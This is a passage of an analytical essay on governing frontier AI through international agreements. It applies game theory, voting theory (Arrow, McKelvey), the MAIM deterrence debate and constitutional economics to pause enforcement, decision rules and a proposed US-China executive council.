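The model makes agreements look somewhat too stable because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit of 74% would fall to 68%. The model also assumes that an agreement ends at the first detected breach, but real governments would have to decide how to respond to a refused inspection or an unexplained shipment of chips.

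### Would the other side respond?

Detection deters breaches only if the other parties respond. If they punish only half the breaches they discover, the required chance of detection doubles, from 25% to 50% in the first example. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington has usually been reluctant to act on violations because it wanted to protect the arms control process. The institute is sceptical of arms control, but the incentive it describes is real, since a government that has promoted an agreement loses something by declaring that the agreement has failed.

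The obvious punishment for breaching a pause is to resume development, which also hurts the punisher. In Gan's main example, a country that restarts gets a payoff of 1 and one that keeps waiting gets 0.6, so the threat is credible. In Gan's simulation, however, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower advance than join the race, and no amount of monitoring could deter a breach. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous. Extreme danger can therefore make an agreement both more valuable and harder to enforce.

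### Threatening the project itself

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a different response, in which states would stop a rival's bid for dominance through AI by disabling its project, with means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, although MAIM threatens to stop a project in advance rather than to retaliate after an attack. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they recommend that states announce how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent.

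*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says a rival should not cross the line into fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues, and separately David Abecassis, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state whose project is sabotaged loses little more than it would have lost by stopping voluntarily. If success is worth 10 and a failed attempt wastes 2, the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is at least 83%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined state, because protecting a project against attack takes money and time and reveals the state's intentions. This would slow a race, which is a weaker result than deterrence.

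Rivals who can't see each other's AI projects clearly may overlook a dangerous one or attack a harmless one, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Suppose 5 of 100 large projects are dangerous, and intelligence agencies identify 4 of them but also wrongly suspect about 10 of the other 95. About 70% of their alarms would be false. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM includes measures to improve visibility. They are right about the first point, but a false alarm does more harm if governments have already committed themselves to sabotage.

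Abecassis argues that autonomous AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if the process would be faster. An earlier line allows more time, but it also covers more ordinary research and so causes more disputes. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. With Oscar Delaney, he has questioned whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since they are probably only months apart. The reply is that autonomous research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Nobody has observed such a process, so neither side can settle the point with evidence.

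Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence, and they call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence against a state that seeks total power. They argue that rivals would be tempted to attack with or without a doctrine, and that clear steps of escalation would make the first attack less likely to lead to war. That is plausible if both sides understand the steps the same way, but Washington and Beijing have not even published a definition of an AI incident.

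MAIM works best when data centres are both transparent and vulnerable, but Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that the more vulnerable a data centre is, the more dangerous it is to let a rival inspect it. A government would open its sites only if it trusted its rival not to attack projects that had not crossed the agreed line. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that states would still prefer mutual visibility and leverage to an all-out race, and that deterrence could grow into international verification. For that to happen, inspectors would need ways to confirm what a data centre is doing without learning how best to disable it.

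## Which decision rule could a body for AI rules use?

Inspectors can report what a data centre is doing, but someone else has to decide whether a state broke the rules and whether a limit should change. States usually give these decisions to a joint body, which needs a rule for turning its members' votes into decisions. Majority voting can fail to give a stable answer even when every member has clear preferences.

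### When majorities go round in circles

Suppose 30 states must choose between a pause, common safety standards and no limits. They form three groups of ten.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious states with no frontier developer | Pause | Standards | No limits |
| States with leading developers | Standards | No limits | Pause |
| States whose developers want to catch up | No limits | Pause | Standards |

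The last ranking makes sense for states that are catching up. They would like to do so without restrictions, but if they can't, they would rather have a pause that stops everyone than standards that only the leading companies can easily afford.

A pause beats standards by 20 votes to 10, because the cautious states and those catching up prefer it. Standards beat having no limits by 20 to 10, with the votes of the cautious and the leading states. But having no limits beats a pause by 20 to 10, with the votes of the leading states and those catching up, so whichever option the body adopts, 20 of its members would prefer another.

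The result then depends on the order of the votes, for example when the chair puts two options to a vote and the winner faces the third.

| First vote | Option that enters last | Result if states vote for what they prefer | Result if states think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or standards | No limits | No limits | Standards |
| Standards or no limits | Pause | Pause | No limits |
| No limits or pause | Standards | Standards | Pause |

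In the top row, a pause wins the first vote and then loses to no limits, the option the cautious states like least. If those states foresee this, they vote for standards in the first round, and standards then beat no limits. Even when states think ahead, the chair can still get any of the three outcomes by choosing the order of the votes.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer rule would not solve the problem in general. With at least three options and two or more voters, no rule based on the voters' rankings meets all of these conditions:

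- It works whatever rankings the voters have.
- It ranks all the options consistently, so if a pause ranks above standards and standards above no limits, a pause also ranks above no limits.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two, and not on where they place a third.
- No single voter always gets its way regardless of the others.

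Majority voting breaks the consistency condition, as the 30 states found. A points system is consistent, but how states rank a third option can change which of the other two wins. Suppose five states give 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. Three rank a pause first, standards second and no limits last, and two rank standards first, no limits second and a pause last. Standards win with 7 points against 6 for a pause. If the two states instead rank a pause second and no limits last, a pause wins by 8 to 7, although no state has changed its preference between a pause and standards.

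Arrow's theorem shows that every decision rule fails for some set of rankings, but the states' actual rankings may not produce a failure. It therefore does not prove that votes always cycle or that states cannot agree. With only two options, majority voting meets all the theorem's conditions. The theorem also does not account for how strongly each state feels, so it does not cover bargains in which a state accepts a rule it dislikes in return for something it values more.

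Majority voting is stable when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on a line so that each state likes options less the further they are from its favourite in either direction. Here the natural line runs from no limits through standards to a pause. If the states that are catching up preferred standards to a pause, their ranking would fit that line, and standards would beat both alternatives by 20 to 10. In the original example no line works, because the middle option can't be any group's last choice, and each of the three options is some group's last choice.

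### Who controls the agenda?

Preferences are less likely to fit on a single line when an agreement combines a training cap, inspection rights and access to chips. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that when policy has several dimensions, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other, even one that is worse for everyone than the starting point. The table shows how, with invented payoffs for three states.

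| Package | A gets | B gets | C gets | Who prefers it to the package before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
| First proposal | 6 | 6 | 0 | A and B |
| Second proposal | 7 | 0 | 1 | A and C |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 | B and C |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, yet all three states end up worse off than when they started.

McKelvey did not prove that this will happen in practice. According to *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989), the chair would have to know every voter's preferences and be free to make as many proposals as it likes, however extreme. The voters would have to support anything slightly better than the last proposal without thinking ahead. Feld and colleagues also show that when the voters' positions are fairly balanced around a centre, moving far from it takes an impractically long series of votes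 or wild swings between proposals. They expect most real votes to end somewhere near the middle.

Requiring a final vote between the surviving proposal and the status quo, as parliamentary procedure in Britain and America normally does, can prevent the worst results. In the example, the third proposal would then lose by three votes to none. The first proposal would still pass, so this restriction on the agenda does not stop a majority from exploiting a minority.

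*Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) considers voting on one issue at a time. Suppose three states want training caps of strictness 2, 5 and 8, and inspections of strictness 9, 4 and 3. Separate votes produce the middle position on each issue, a cap of 5 and inspections of 4, provided that what a state wants on one issue does not depend on the other. This result is stable, but states can no longer trade a concession on caps for one on inspections.

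### What each veto costs

A veto player is a party whose consent is needed for any change. Suppose the present rules stand at 4 on the earlier strictness scale, where 10 is a complete pause. Each state accepts any change that brings the rules closer to its own ideal.

| Ideals of the states with a veto | Changes that can pass |
|---|---|
| 8 | Anything above 4 |
| 8 and 6 | Above 4 and below 8 |
| 8, 6 and 5 | Above 4 and below 6 |
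| 8, 6, 5 and 3 | None |

Adding a veto player never enlarges the set of possible changes, and leaves it the same if the new player accepts everything that the others accept. When no change can pass, events can make some changes possible again. For example, if an accident raised every state's ideal by 2, the most reluctant state would want 5, and changes between 4 and 6 could pass.

A veto lets a state block changes to the rules in force. It therefore helps states that oppose a cap on training until a cap is adopted, and then helps states that want to keep it.

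### Four rules compared

International bodies use different decision rules. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, note that NATO decides by unanimity, while the international standards organisation ISO switched from unanimity to majority voting in the 1970s. The International Monetary Fund gives its members votes largely according to their financial contributions. Under a two-key rule, two named parties must each approve a decision. Most European Union laws, for example, need approval from both the European Parliament and the council of national governments.

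To compare these rules, suppose a body has ten members, two of them large states with frontier AI programmes. Each member has an 80% chance of supporting any proposal, independently of the others. Under weighted voting, each large state has 30 votes and each small one has 5, and a proposal needs more than 50 votes to pass.

| Rule | Existing example | Chance that a proposal passes | Who can block it |
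|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (six of ten) | ISO | 97% | Any five members |
| Weighted votes | International Monetary Fund | 94% | Both large states, or one of them with four small ones |
| Two keys, held by the large states | European Union law-making | 64% | Either large state |
| Consensus | NATO | 11% | Any member |

Majority voting is usually the fastest rule, because supporters can stop negotiating once they have six votes. Consensus protects every minority but is slow, because the last state to agree can hold out for concessions. A two-key rule is quick when the two key holders agree but produces no decision when they don't, and it gives the other eight members no protection. Weighted votes protect large states from small ones, but not the reverse.

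In practice, allies tend to vote together, so their votes are not independent. This makes consensus easier among allies and harder between two rival camps.

### Why sovereign states often need unanimity

The comparison, which assumes that outvoted members comply, seems to favour majority voting. Maggi and Morelli asked which rule works best when nobody can force members to comply. In their model, an organisation considers one joint action after another, and each succeeds only if every member takes part. The members choose their decision rule before they know which actions they will favour, an assumption that the next section examines.

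Suppose three states each have an even chance of favouring each action. A successful action gives each state 16. Participating takes 8 from a state in favour and 24 from a state against, so the first has a net gain of 8 and the second a net loss of 8.

Under unanimity, the states act only when all three are in favour, which happens one time in eight, so each gains 1 per decision on average. Under majority voting, they also act when two are in favour and one is against, which happens three times in eight. The average gain per state in those cases is 8/3, which adds another 1 per decision. Each state therefore gains an average of 2 per decision under majority voting, twice as much as under unanimity.

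But a state that loses a vote can save 8 by refusing to take part. Suppose that the others then end all cooperation, so the state gives up 2 in every later decision. With a discount factor of *δ*, it complies only when

8 ≤ 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which means *δ* must be at least 0.8. At 0.9, future cooperation is worth 18 and the state complies. At 0.7 it is worth only about 4.7, so the state refuses and majority voting collapses. Unanimity still works, because no state ever has to do something that it voted against.

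In a larger organisation, raising the required majority from 60% to 90% would make defeats rarer but would not solve the problem, because a defeated state would still save 8 by refusing and would have less future cooperation to lose. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that the best workable rule is either the ideal majority or unanimity, never something in between.

States have a higher *δ* when their governments are stable and the organisation makes decisions often. Majority voting is also easier to sustain among states with similar interests. If the three states always agreed on half of all issues, majority voting would be worth 3 per decision and could be sustained at a *δ* of about 0.73 or higher. Paying the outvoted states also helps, although states may refuse to pay, and a state that favours an action may vote against it to collect the money.

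This suggests that rules for frontier AI would have to begin with unanimity. The main parties are rivals and would seldom vote on a training limit. If they expect one system to decide the contest between them, they also give little weight to later decisions. Majority voting could come sooner for technical matters, such as the format of incident reports, where an outvoted state loses little. In the model, an organisation may use majority voting for minor issues and unanimity for important ones, much as the European Union does. It may also move from unanimity to majority voting as it grows, but never the reverse.

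These predictions match several real organisations, but Maggi and Morelli designed the model to explain those cases, so the match is not an independent test. They also consider actions that willing members can take without the others. That version assumes that states which stay out get little of the benefit. The assumption fits access to shared technology better than it fits a lower risk of catastrophe, which is a public good.

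In Maggi and Morelli's main model, all members are identical. They suspect that if some members were more powerful, the best rule would often give only those members a veto, because they would have the least to lose if the organisation broke up. Caro-Burnett (2020), in *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, modelled unequal members and found that the best rule is a system of voting weights, which in some cases resembles the distribution of power in the United Nations. Over a wide range of discount factors, only some countries get votes. But "best" can have a narrow meaning here, since Caro-Burnett gives no weight to the welfare of one group of countries.

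### A council of two

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives the most power to the two strongest AI states. It is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence until the world can do so safely, which they think may take decades. Besides the limits on new training runs described earlier, it bans using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. It also restricts research into better training methods, because these would let developers build dangerous systems with less computing power.

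An Executive Council governs the agreement. It begins with two members, the United States and China, and may admit others. The Council appoints a Director-General, who heads the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day.

| Decision | Who makes it | What happens if the two countries disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Change a training limit permanently | The technical body proposes, and either Council member can veto | The old limit stays |
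| Change a limit in an emergency | The Director-General | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Approve a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | The run does not start |
| Order an inspection of a suspected site | The Council, by consensus | No inspection takes place |
| Amend the agreement | The Council, by consensus | The agreement stays as it is |

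Because each of the Council's two members has a veto, its votes cannot cycle among the same proposals, and no chair can lead it through a series of votes to a result that both members dislike. The two-key approval of training runs also makes deadlock safer. If Washington and Beijing disagree under the draft, the limit stays in place, whereas today their disagreement means there is no limit.

A fixed limit can still weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If the research restrictions failed to slow this trend, a run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now could match one of 9 × 10²⁴ operations today. Either country could then block the permanent tightening that would restore the original level of safety.

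The rule for inspections is the draft's weakest point. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese data centre, the Council could not order an inspection without China's vote, and China would likewise need the United States' vote to have a suspected American one inspected. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country run its own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learns. The draft also allows any party with credible evidence of a superintelligence project to take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. The Council reviews such an action only afterwards, so an attack on a data centre, unlike an inspection, would need no vote.

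### The states outside the council

Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join, but their draft gives countries outside the Council little power. These countries can recommend amendments, which the Council can ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. The Council may invite some of them to its debates. An amendment takes effect for every country that has joined as soon as the Council's members agree on it.

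A state in this position could object that two foreign governments would be able to rewrite its obligations. A laboratory in Brazil or France would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for any training run above 10²² operations, which 16 H100 chips can complete in about a week, while Brazil and France would have no such power over laboratories in California or Hangzhou. The draft denies AI chips to states outside the agreement and leaves them open to Protective Actions. Developing countries that want computing power more than regulation would have particular reason to see this as pressure to join.

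Taiwan's position is harder still. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but Scher and colleagues do not expect it to sign the agreement. They suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then carry out some of the most important controls without a formal say in setting them. China might also object to the arrangement, even with a seat on the Council, because it has called for the United Nations to have the central role.

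Scher and colleagues argue that the small Council can respond quickly and reflects where power lies. They accept that other major powers will join the agreement only if it serves their interests, and they leave the Council's final membership to negotiation. But each new member would also have a veto. If each member independently supports a proposal 80% of the time, expanding the Council from two members to five would cut the chance of agreement from 64% to 33%.

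The other states could get a collective voice without making amendments much harder to pass. In the ten-member example, requiring the consent of both large states and at least five of the other eight would lower an amendment's chance of passing only from 64% to 60%. No small state could block a change alone, but any four together could block one that the United States and China had designed at their expense.

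## Can parties agree on basic rules first once they have split into rival coalitions?

A two-member council of the United States and China would give each a veto and leave other states with little say. Whether a party accepts such an arrangement depends on which decisions it expects to win or lose. Agreement would be easier if the parties chose their decision rule before they knew who would benefit.

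The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory on this idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They distinguish two levels of choice. At the constitutional level, parties choose the rules for making later decisions. They then make those decisions, each in its own interest. Buchanan and Tullock argue that parties who would quarrel over many of the decisions can still agree on the rules.

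### The two costs of a decision rule

The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* compares decision rules by the burden each would place on a single member. One part of this burden is the expected harm from decisions that others make against the member's will. This harm falls as more members have to agree, and it is zero under unanimity, when any member can block a decision. The other part is the time and effort members spend reaching a decision, which rises steeply near unanimity because supporters can no longer replace a member who holds out for too much.

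A member prefers the rule with the lowest total cost. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Members who must agree, out of ten | Expected harm from being outvoted | Cost of reaching a decision | Total cost | Total cost if being outvoted is three times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 37 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 27 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The best requirement is eight votes when little is at stake and unanimity when being outvoted would do serious harm. Buchanan and Tullock see a simple majority as just one of many possible rules. Another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, concludes that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching a decision took almost no time or effort.

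The decision rule also affects whether a joint body is worth having. If each state loses 17 without common rules on the serious matter, a body that decides by unanimity is better than no body, but one that needs only eight votes is worse.

### Why would everyone accept the same rule?

The parties also need a way to choose the decision rule. Buchanan and Tullock assume that everyone has to agree on it, because otherwise the parties would need a rule for choosing the rule, and so on without end. Requiring unanimity seems to bring back the problem of holdouts. They answer that a party choosing a rule for many future decisions does not know which issues will come up or whether it will be in the majority. It expects to win some votes and lose others, so self-interest leads it to a rule that suits an average member. Maggi and Morelli make the same assumption in their model of voting.

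Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *The Reason of Rules*, call this condition the veil of uncertainty. The veil thickens when a rule covers more cases and lasts longer. In their example, a dairy farmer would oppose a cut in the support price of milk but might accept a general rule against political control of any price, because the general rule's effect on one farm is harder to foresee. A rule that treats everyone alike also gives a party less to gain by holding out.

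Uncertainty makes people avoid rules that could be disastrous for them. Brennan and Buchanan imagine a community that picks one member at random and lets that person decide whom to imprison and for how long. Every member has the same chance of being picked, yet almost nobody would agree to the arrangement.

### From an even chance to a lasting majority

Suppose each majority decision gives each winner 3 and each loser −4, while decisions by unanimity are worth 0.2 to each party on average. A party that wins with probability *p* expects 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*) from each majority decision.

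| Chance of winning a vote | Expected payoff from majority voting | Payoff from unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.3 | 0.2 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 0.2 |

When both parties have an even chance of winning a vote, both prefer unanimity. Once they have split into lasting coalitions, one of which wins 90% of the votes, the stronger coalition prefers majority voting and the weaker one still wants unanimity, even though the payoffs are the same. The stronger coalition's preference switches at a 60% chance of winning, so even a moderate advantage is enough to divide the parties.

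Uncertainty about who will win helps only if the parties recognise it. If each is confident that it will win 65% of the votes, each expects 0.55 from majority voting, and both prefer it to unanimity. But they cannot both be right, and their average payoff will be −0.5.

The philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" resembles Buchanan's veil of uncertainty but has a different purpose. It is a thought experiment for working out what is just. People imagine choosing principles of justice without knowing their own characteristics, circumstances or idea of a good life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. Buchanan's veil describes what real parties don't know about their future.

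The two veils lead to different choices for the coalition that wins 90% of votes. Behind Rawls's veil, it would not know that it was the stronger one, and it would reject majority voting because the two positions average −0.5 and the worse one brings −3.3. In a real negotiation, it knows its strength and wants majority voting. Rawls's method can show that unanimity is fair to both coalitions, but it gives no reason to expect the stronger one to accept it.

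According to Buchanan and Tullock, a party would support a rule designed for its own advantage only if it could foresee the issues and the results, and knew of another rule that would suit it better. It would also have to be sure that its gains on some issues outweighed its losses on others, which they think would take almost complete foresight. Finally, everyone else would have to agree to the biased rule. A weaker party can therefore block a bad rule, but it can't secure a fair one, because the stronger party can also refuse.

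Buchanan and Tullock accept this limit. They write that their analysis has "little relevance" for a society that is sharply divided into predictable coalitions, if one coalition is clearly stronger when the society chooses its constitution. They add that very different groups can still agree if people can move between them, because coalitions then seldom last.

### How much power should a divided body give its leaders?

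*Endogenous Political Institutions* (Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi, 2002) studies what share of votes should be needed to block a leader. The larger the share, the more "insulated" the leader is. If blocking takes 30% of votes, a measure needs 70% support to pass. An insulated leader can push through useful reforms that some members dislike, but can also take members' property more easily. In the paper's basic model, the best blocking share is 50% minus an amount that grows with the probability and cost of such abuse.

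When members are polarised, it can be better to insulate leaders more, because firm opponents would otherwise block too many useful reforms. Suppose the fear of abuse lowers the best blocking share (the share of members needed to stop a measure) to 30%, so a measure needs 70% support. If a quarter of the members then move to each extreme, the formula raises the blocking share to 45%, and a measure needs only 55% support.

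The opposite is true if members are strongly averse to risk. Polarisation then makes each member more likely to be badly hurt by a reform, so members want more power to block reforms. This case fits frontier AI better, because a state that lost a vote on training limits might think its security was at stake.

Both results assume that members choose the rule before they know their own position. Aghion and colleagues also consider members who already know it. A minority that is certain it will always appoint the leaders gives those leaders almost unlimited power. A wealthy group that expects poorer voters to gain influence wants a rule that makes it easy to block new taxes. If everyone must agree on the rule, the members with the most to lose can veto any blocking share higher than the one they prefer.

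By the same reasoning, a coalition that expects to keep its lead in AI should want a powerful agency whose head it appoints. If it expects to fall behind its rival, it should want both sides to have vetoes. So if a leading state offered its rival a lasting veto, that would be some evidence that it doubted it would keep its lead.

### When do two rivals prefer a constitution to conflict?

Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, studies two groups that already know their strength and repeatedly face the same dispute. A constitution sets each group's chance of winning the power to decide and limits how far the winner can go. A group that breaks the constitution starts a lasting conflict. The winner of a conflict gets everything it wants on the disputed issue, but both sides bear costs.

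Suppose the possible outcomes run from 0, which B wants, to 1, which A wants. A would win a conflict 80% of the time. Conflict lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 per round, and the discount factor *δ* is 0.8. Under the constitution, A wins two contests out of three. The winner sets the outcome, but A can go no higher than 0.85 and B no lower than 0.55. The table shows each party's total value from the present round and all later ones.

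| Situation | Value of keeping the constitution | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| A has won the contest | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| A has lost the contest | 3.55 | 3.50 |
| B has won the contest | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| B has lost the contest | 1.15 | 0.50 |

Neither side gains by breaking the constitution, whether it wins or loses a contest. The terms favour A because B would do badly in a conflict. The constitution also keeps the stakes of each contest low, since A gets at least 0.55 even when it loses.

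Grossman derives a condition for each party that has to hold before any such constitution can work. The condition for A is

*c*<sub>A</sub> + *δc*<sub>B</sub> ≥ (1 − *δ*)*Q*<sub>A</sub>,

where *c* is a party's cost of conflict divided by the importance of the dispute to it, and *Q*<sub>A</sub> is A's chance of winning a conflict. The condition for B has the same form with the parties reversed, and B meets it in every row of the next table.

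| Change from the example | Left side for A | Right side for A | Can a constitution work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.16 | Yes |
| The dispute becomes twice as important to both | 0.09 | 0.16 | No |
| A's chance of winning a conflict rises to 95% | 0.18 | 0.19 | No |
| *δ* falls to 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.24 | No |

Each of these changes could happen in a contest over AI. The dispute becomes more important if governments see superintelligence as a decisive prize. A longer lead raises the leader's chance of winning, and *δ* falls if both sides think the next system may decide the contest. If the harm from conflict includes a catastrophe for both sides, fear of it instead makes a constitution easier to keep.

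Grossman applies the theory to the American Civil War. For 70 years, Northern and Southern politicians settled disputes over slavery through constitutional compromise, at the expense of the enslaved people, who had no say. Equal numbers in the Senate protected the slave states. By mid-century, the North had more people and was about to gain more states, and in 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying a single Southern state. That December, the proposed Crittenden Compromise would have given slavery explicit constitutional protection where it existed and in some territories. Both sides rejected it, and eleven states seceded.

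The shift in power explains why the old constitution failed. Grossman argues that the two sides could not write a new one because the dispute had become more important to both. Northern workers wanted free land in the West, and slaveholders wanted to extend slavery, which had become more profitable. Both sides may also have underestimated how destructive the war would be, which killed about 600,000 men.

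His other case is Germany in 1933. The Nazis failed to win enough seats to establish a dictatorship lawfully, and they had a good chance of taking power by force without losing much. They wanted that power so much that no limit on the winner would have satisfied both them and their opponents.

The two cases illustrate the theory but do not test it well. Grossman infers how much each side cared from accounts written after the constitutions had failed, and he does not examine comparable constitutions that survived. His model also treats the balance of strength as fixed, so it leaves out the fear of a growing rival that made promises unreliable in Powell's work. The American case is still a clear warning about AI, because the slave states' protection depended on a balance in the Senate that population growth and new states could upset.

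### Coordination and acquiescence

The political theorist Russell Hardin and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that a constitution can also last because it helps people act together. Young (2023), in *The limits of generality for constitutional design*, finds this the most convincing explanation of why written constitutions restrain governments. Suppose two groups can resist a ruler who breaks the rules, but they succeed only if both resist. A group that resists alone loses 1, but if both resist, each has a net gain of 2. With a written rule, both groups know what counts as a breach, so each can expect the other to resist.

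This explanation fits a body with many members better than a contest between two powers. If the stronger of two coalitions breaks an agreement, the weaker one has nobody else to coordinate with. But allies and companies within a coalition might also object to an obvious breach. Clear definitions, which the US-China incident channel still lacks, would help them do so.

Young adds that writing down a rule achieves nothing if the rule contradicts what people expect, and is redundant if everyone already accepts it. Writing it down is useful when it spreads an expectation that only some people hold.

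*Constitutional catallaxy* questions whether people ever fully agree on basic rules. It argues that people may go along with a system of government without truly accepting it. Agreement remains incomplete because each person knows only part of what matters and some antagonism in society persists. "Catallaxy" is the economist Friedrich Hayek's word for an order that arises from exchange.

The rivals in Grossman's constitution comply only because conflict would be worse, and that is enough to keep it in place. But a party that merely acquiesces in a rule leaves once it would be better off outside, while one that believes in the rule may keep it even to its own disadvantage. For example, a state that joins an AI agreement only to obtain chips might quit once it can make its own. Negotiators who treat signatures as proof that the parties believe in the rules could therefore overestimate how long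 a treaty will last.

### What would stop the stronger coalition from changing the rules?

A mutual veto gives both sides the same payoff as unanimity, 0.2, but the stronger coalition gives up 2.1 per decision if it could otherwise have had majority voting. The Southern politician John C. Calhoun proposed such a veto for the United States, with one president for the North and another for the South. Northern interests had worked hard to end the balance in the Senate and would not have accepted one in the presidency.

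Rival states are in a different position because neither can impose majority voting on the other, so their alternative to a mutual veto is no agreement. If no agreement is worth 0 to each, both accept unanimity for a gain of 0.2. If a longer lead makes no agreement worth 1 to the stronger state, that state refuses. A mutual veto therefore lasts only as long as the weaker state can make the stronger one worse off by leaving.

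Buchanan also favoured the generality principle, which holds that the benefits and burdens of government should fall broadly on everyone. If a coalition must accept the limits it imposes on others, each vote matters less. Suppose this changes the payoffs to 1 for the winners and −0.5 for the losers. The coalition that wins 90% of votes then expects 0.85 per vote, and the other expects −0.35. The stronger side still prefers majority voting to unanimity, but its gain from majority voting falls from 2.1 to 0.65, so it has less reason to fight over the rule.

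A rule worded the same for everyone can still favour one side. If the leader has already trained a model with 10²⁷ operations and its rival has reached only 10²⁶, a ban on new runs above 10²⁶ binds both but preserves the leader's advantage.

Parties can also reinterpret a general rule later. Young describes how, in 1824, the US Supreme Court used Congress's power over interstate commerce to strike down shipping monopolies that states had granted. From the 1930s, the court let Congress regulate almost any economic activity under the same power. Young therefore thinks that rules of procedure may keep rules general more effectively than a written ban on discrimination. For AI, that could mean agreeing in advance who inspects a site and who settles disputes about the results. The stronger coalition has a reason to keep a general rule, provided that exempting itself would also free its rival and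 that it does not control the rule's interpretation alone.

Delaying when a rule takes effect can restore some uncertainty. Brennan and Buchanan argue that the longer the delay, the harder it is for parties to predict how the rule will affect them. In the voting example, suppose there is a fixed chance each year that the two coalitions swap positions. The next table shows how long the coalitions would have to postpone a vote before the current leader preferred to decide it by unanimity.

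| Chance that the coalitions swap positions each year | Delay needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years |
| 10% | 7 years |
| 30% | 2 years |

AI develops quickly enough that the danger could arrive during the seven-year wait. Delay also helps the parties sign an agreement more than it helps them keep it. As the starting date approaches, the leader will know its position and can withdraw. It would keep to the rule only if withdrawing meant losing something, such as concessions it has been receiving.

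A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date, instead reduces uncertainty about who will gain from the rule. If the coalitions had a 10% chance of swapping places each year, the current leader would win about 77% of annual votes over five years. It would therefore still want majority voting, and would choose unanimity only if the rule covered about 20 annual votes. This supports Brennan and Buchanan's view that parties find short-lived rules harder to agree on because they can foresee who will gain.

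Fearon's work instead suggests a short term, since states have less reason to hold out for better terms if an agreement will soon end. A short term suits rivals who can predict their positions and fear locking in bad terms, while permanence helps parties who cannot predict theirs. A sunset clause also gives the stronger side less reason to break the agreement, because it can wait for the end. But that side does not have to renew, so the weaker side is assured of protection for only one term.

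Side payments can work even if both coalitions know which of them has the majority. The stronger one loses 2.1 per vote by accepting unanimity, and the weaker one gains 3.5. Any payment between these amounts leaves both better off. If the payment is 2.8 and comes before each vote, the stronger coalition could take it and then use its majority. It would lose all later payments, so it keeps the bargain if it values the next vote at least three-quarters as much as the present one.

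A group may refuse to pay even when paying would benefit it. Brennan and Buchanan give the example of land reform that would raise a country's total income enough to compensate the landowners. The beneficiaries might refuse to compensate them because they consider the existing ownership unjust or hope to take the land without paying. Similarly, China could object to paying for relief from American chip controls it considers illegitimate, and Washington could refuse to reward a country it accuses of stealing AI technology.

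Compensation also fails if its recipients do not trust the promise. When Britain abolished slavery in the West Indies, it gave the planters assurances in return for their consent. In the historian Robert Fogel's account, which Grossman follows, American slaveholders believed that Britain had broken those assurances once the planters lost their political influence, and they did not expect to be treated any better themselves.

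Finally, membership that cuts across the coalitions can prevent one side from winning everything. Suppose a coalition wins 90% of votes on training limits but only 30% on other matters, and cares equally about each vote. Once more than half of the votes concern other matters, it wins less than 60% overall and prefers a unanimity rule. Some interests in AI cut across the national divide. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and developers and researchers in both the United States and China have supported safety testing. These firms and researchers might resist their own government if it tried to abandon rules that benefit them. Their resistance would disappear if the rivalry came to dominate every issue, or if governments made loyalty a condition of contracts and export licences.

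### How much do the rivals still not know?

It seems fairly clear which country would benefit from tighter chip controls over the next few years. The longer-term balance is harder to predict, and American assessments of China's progress differ.

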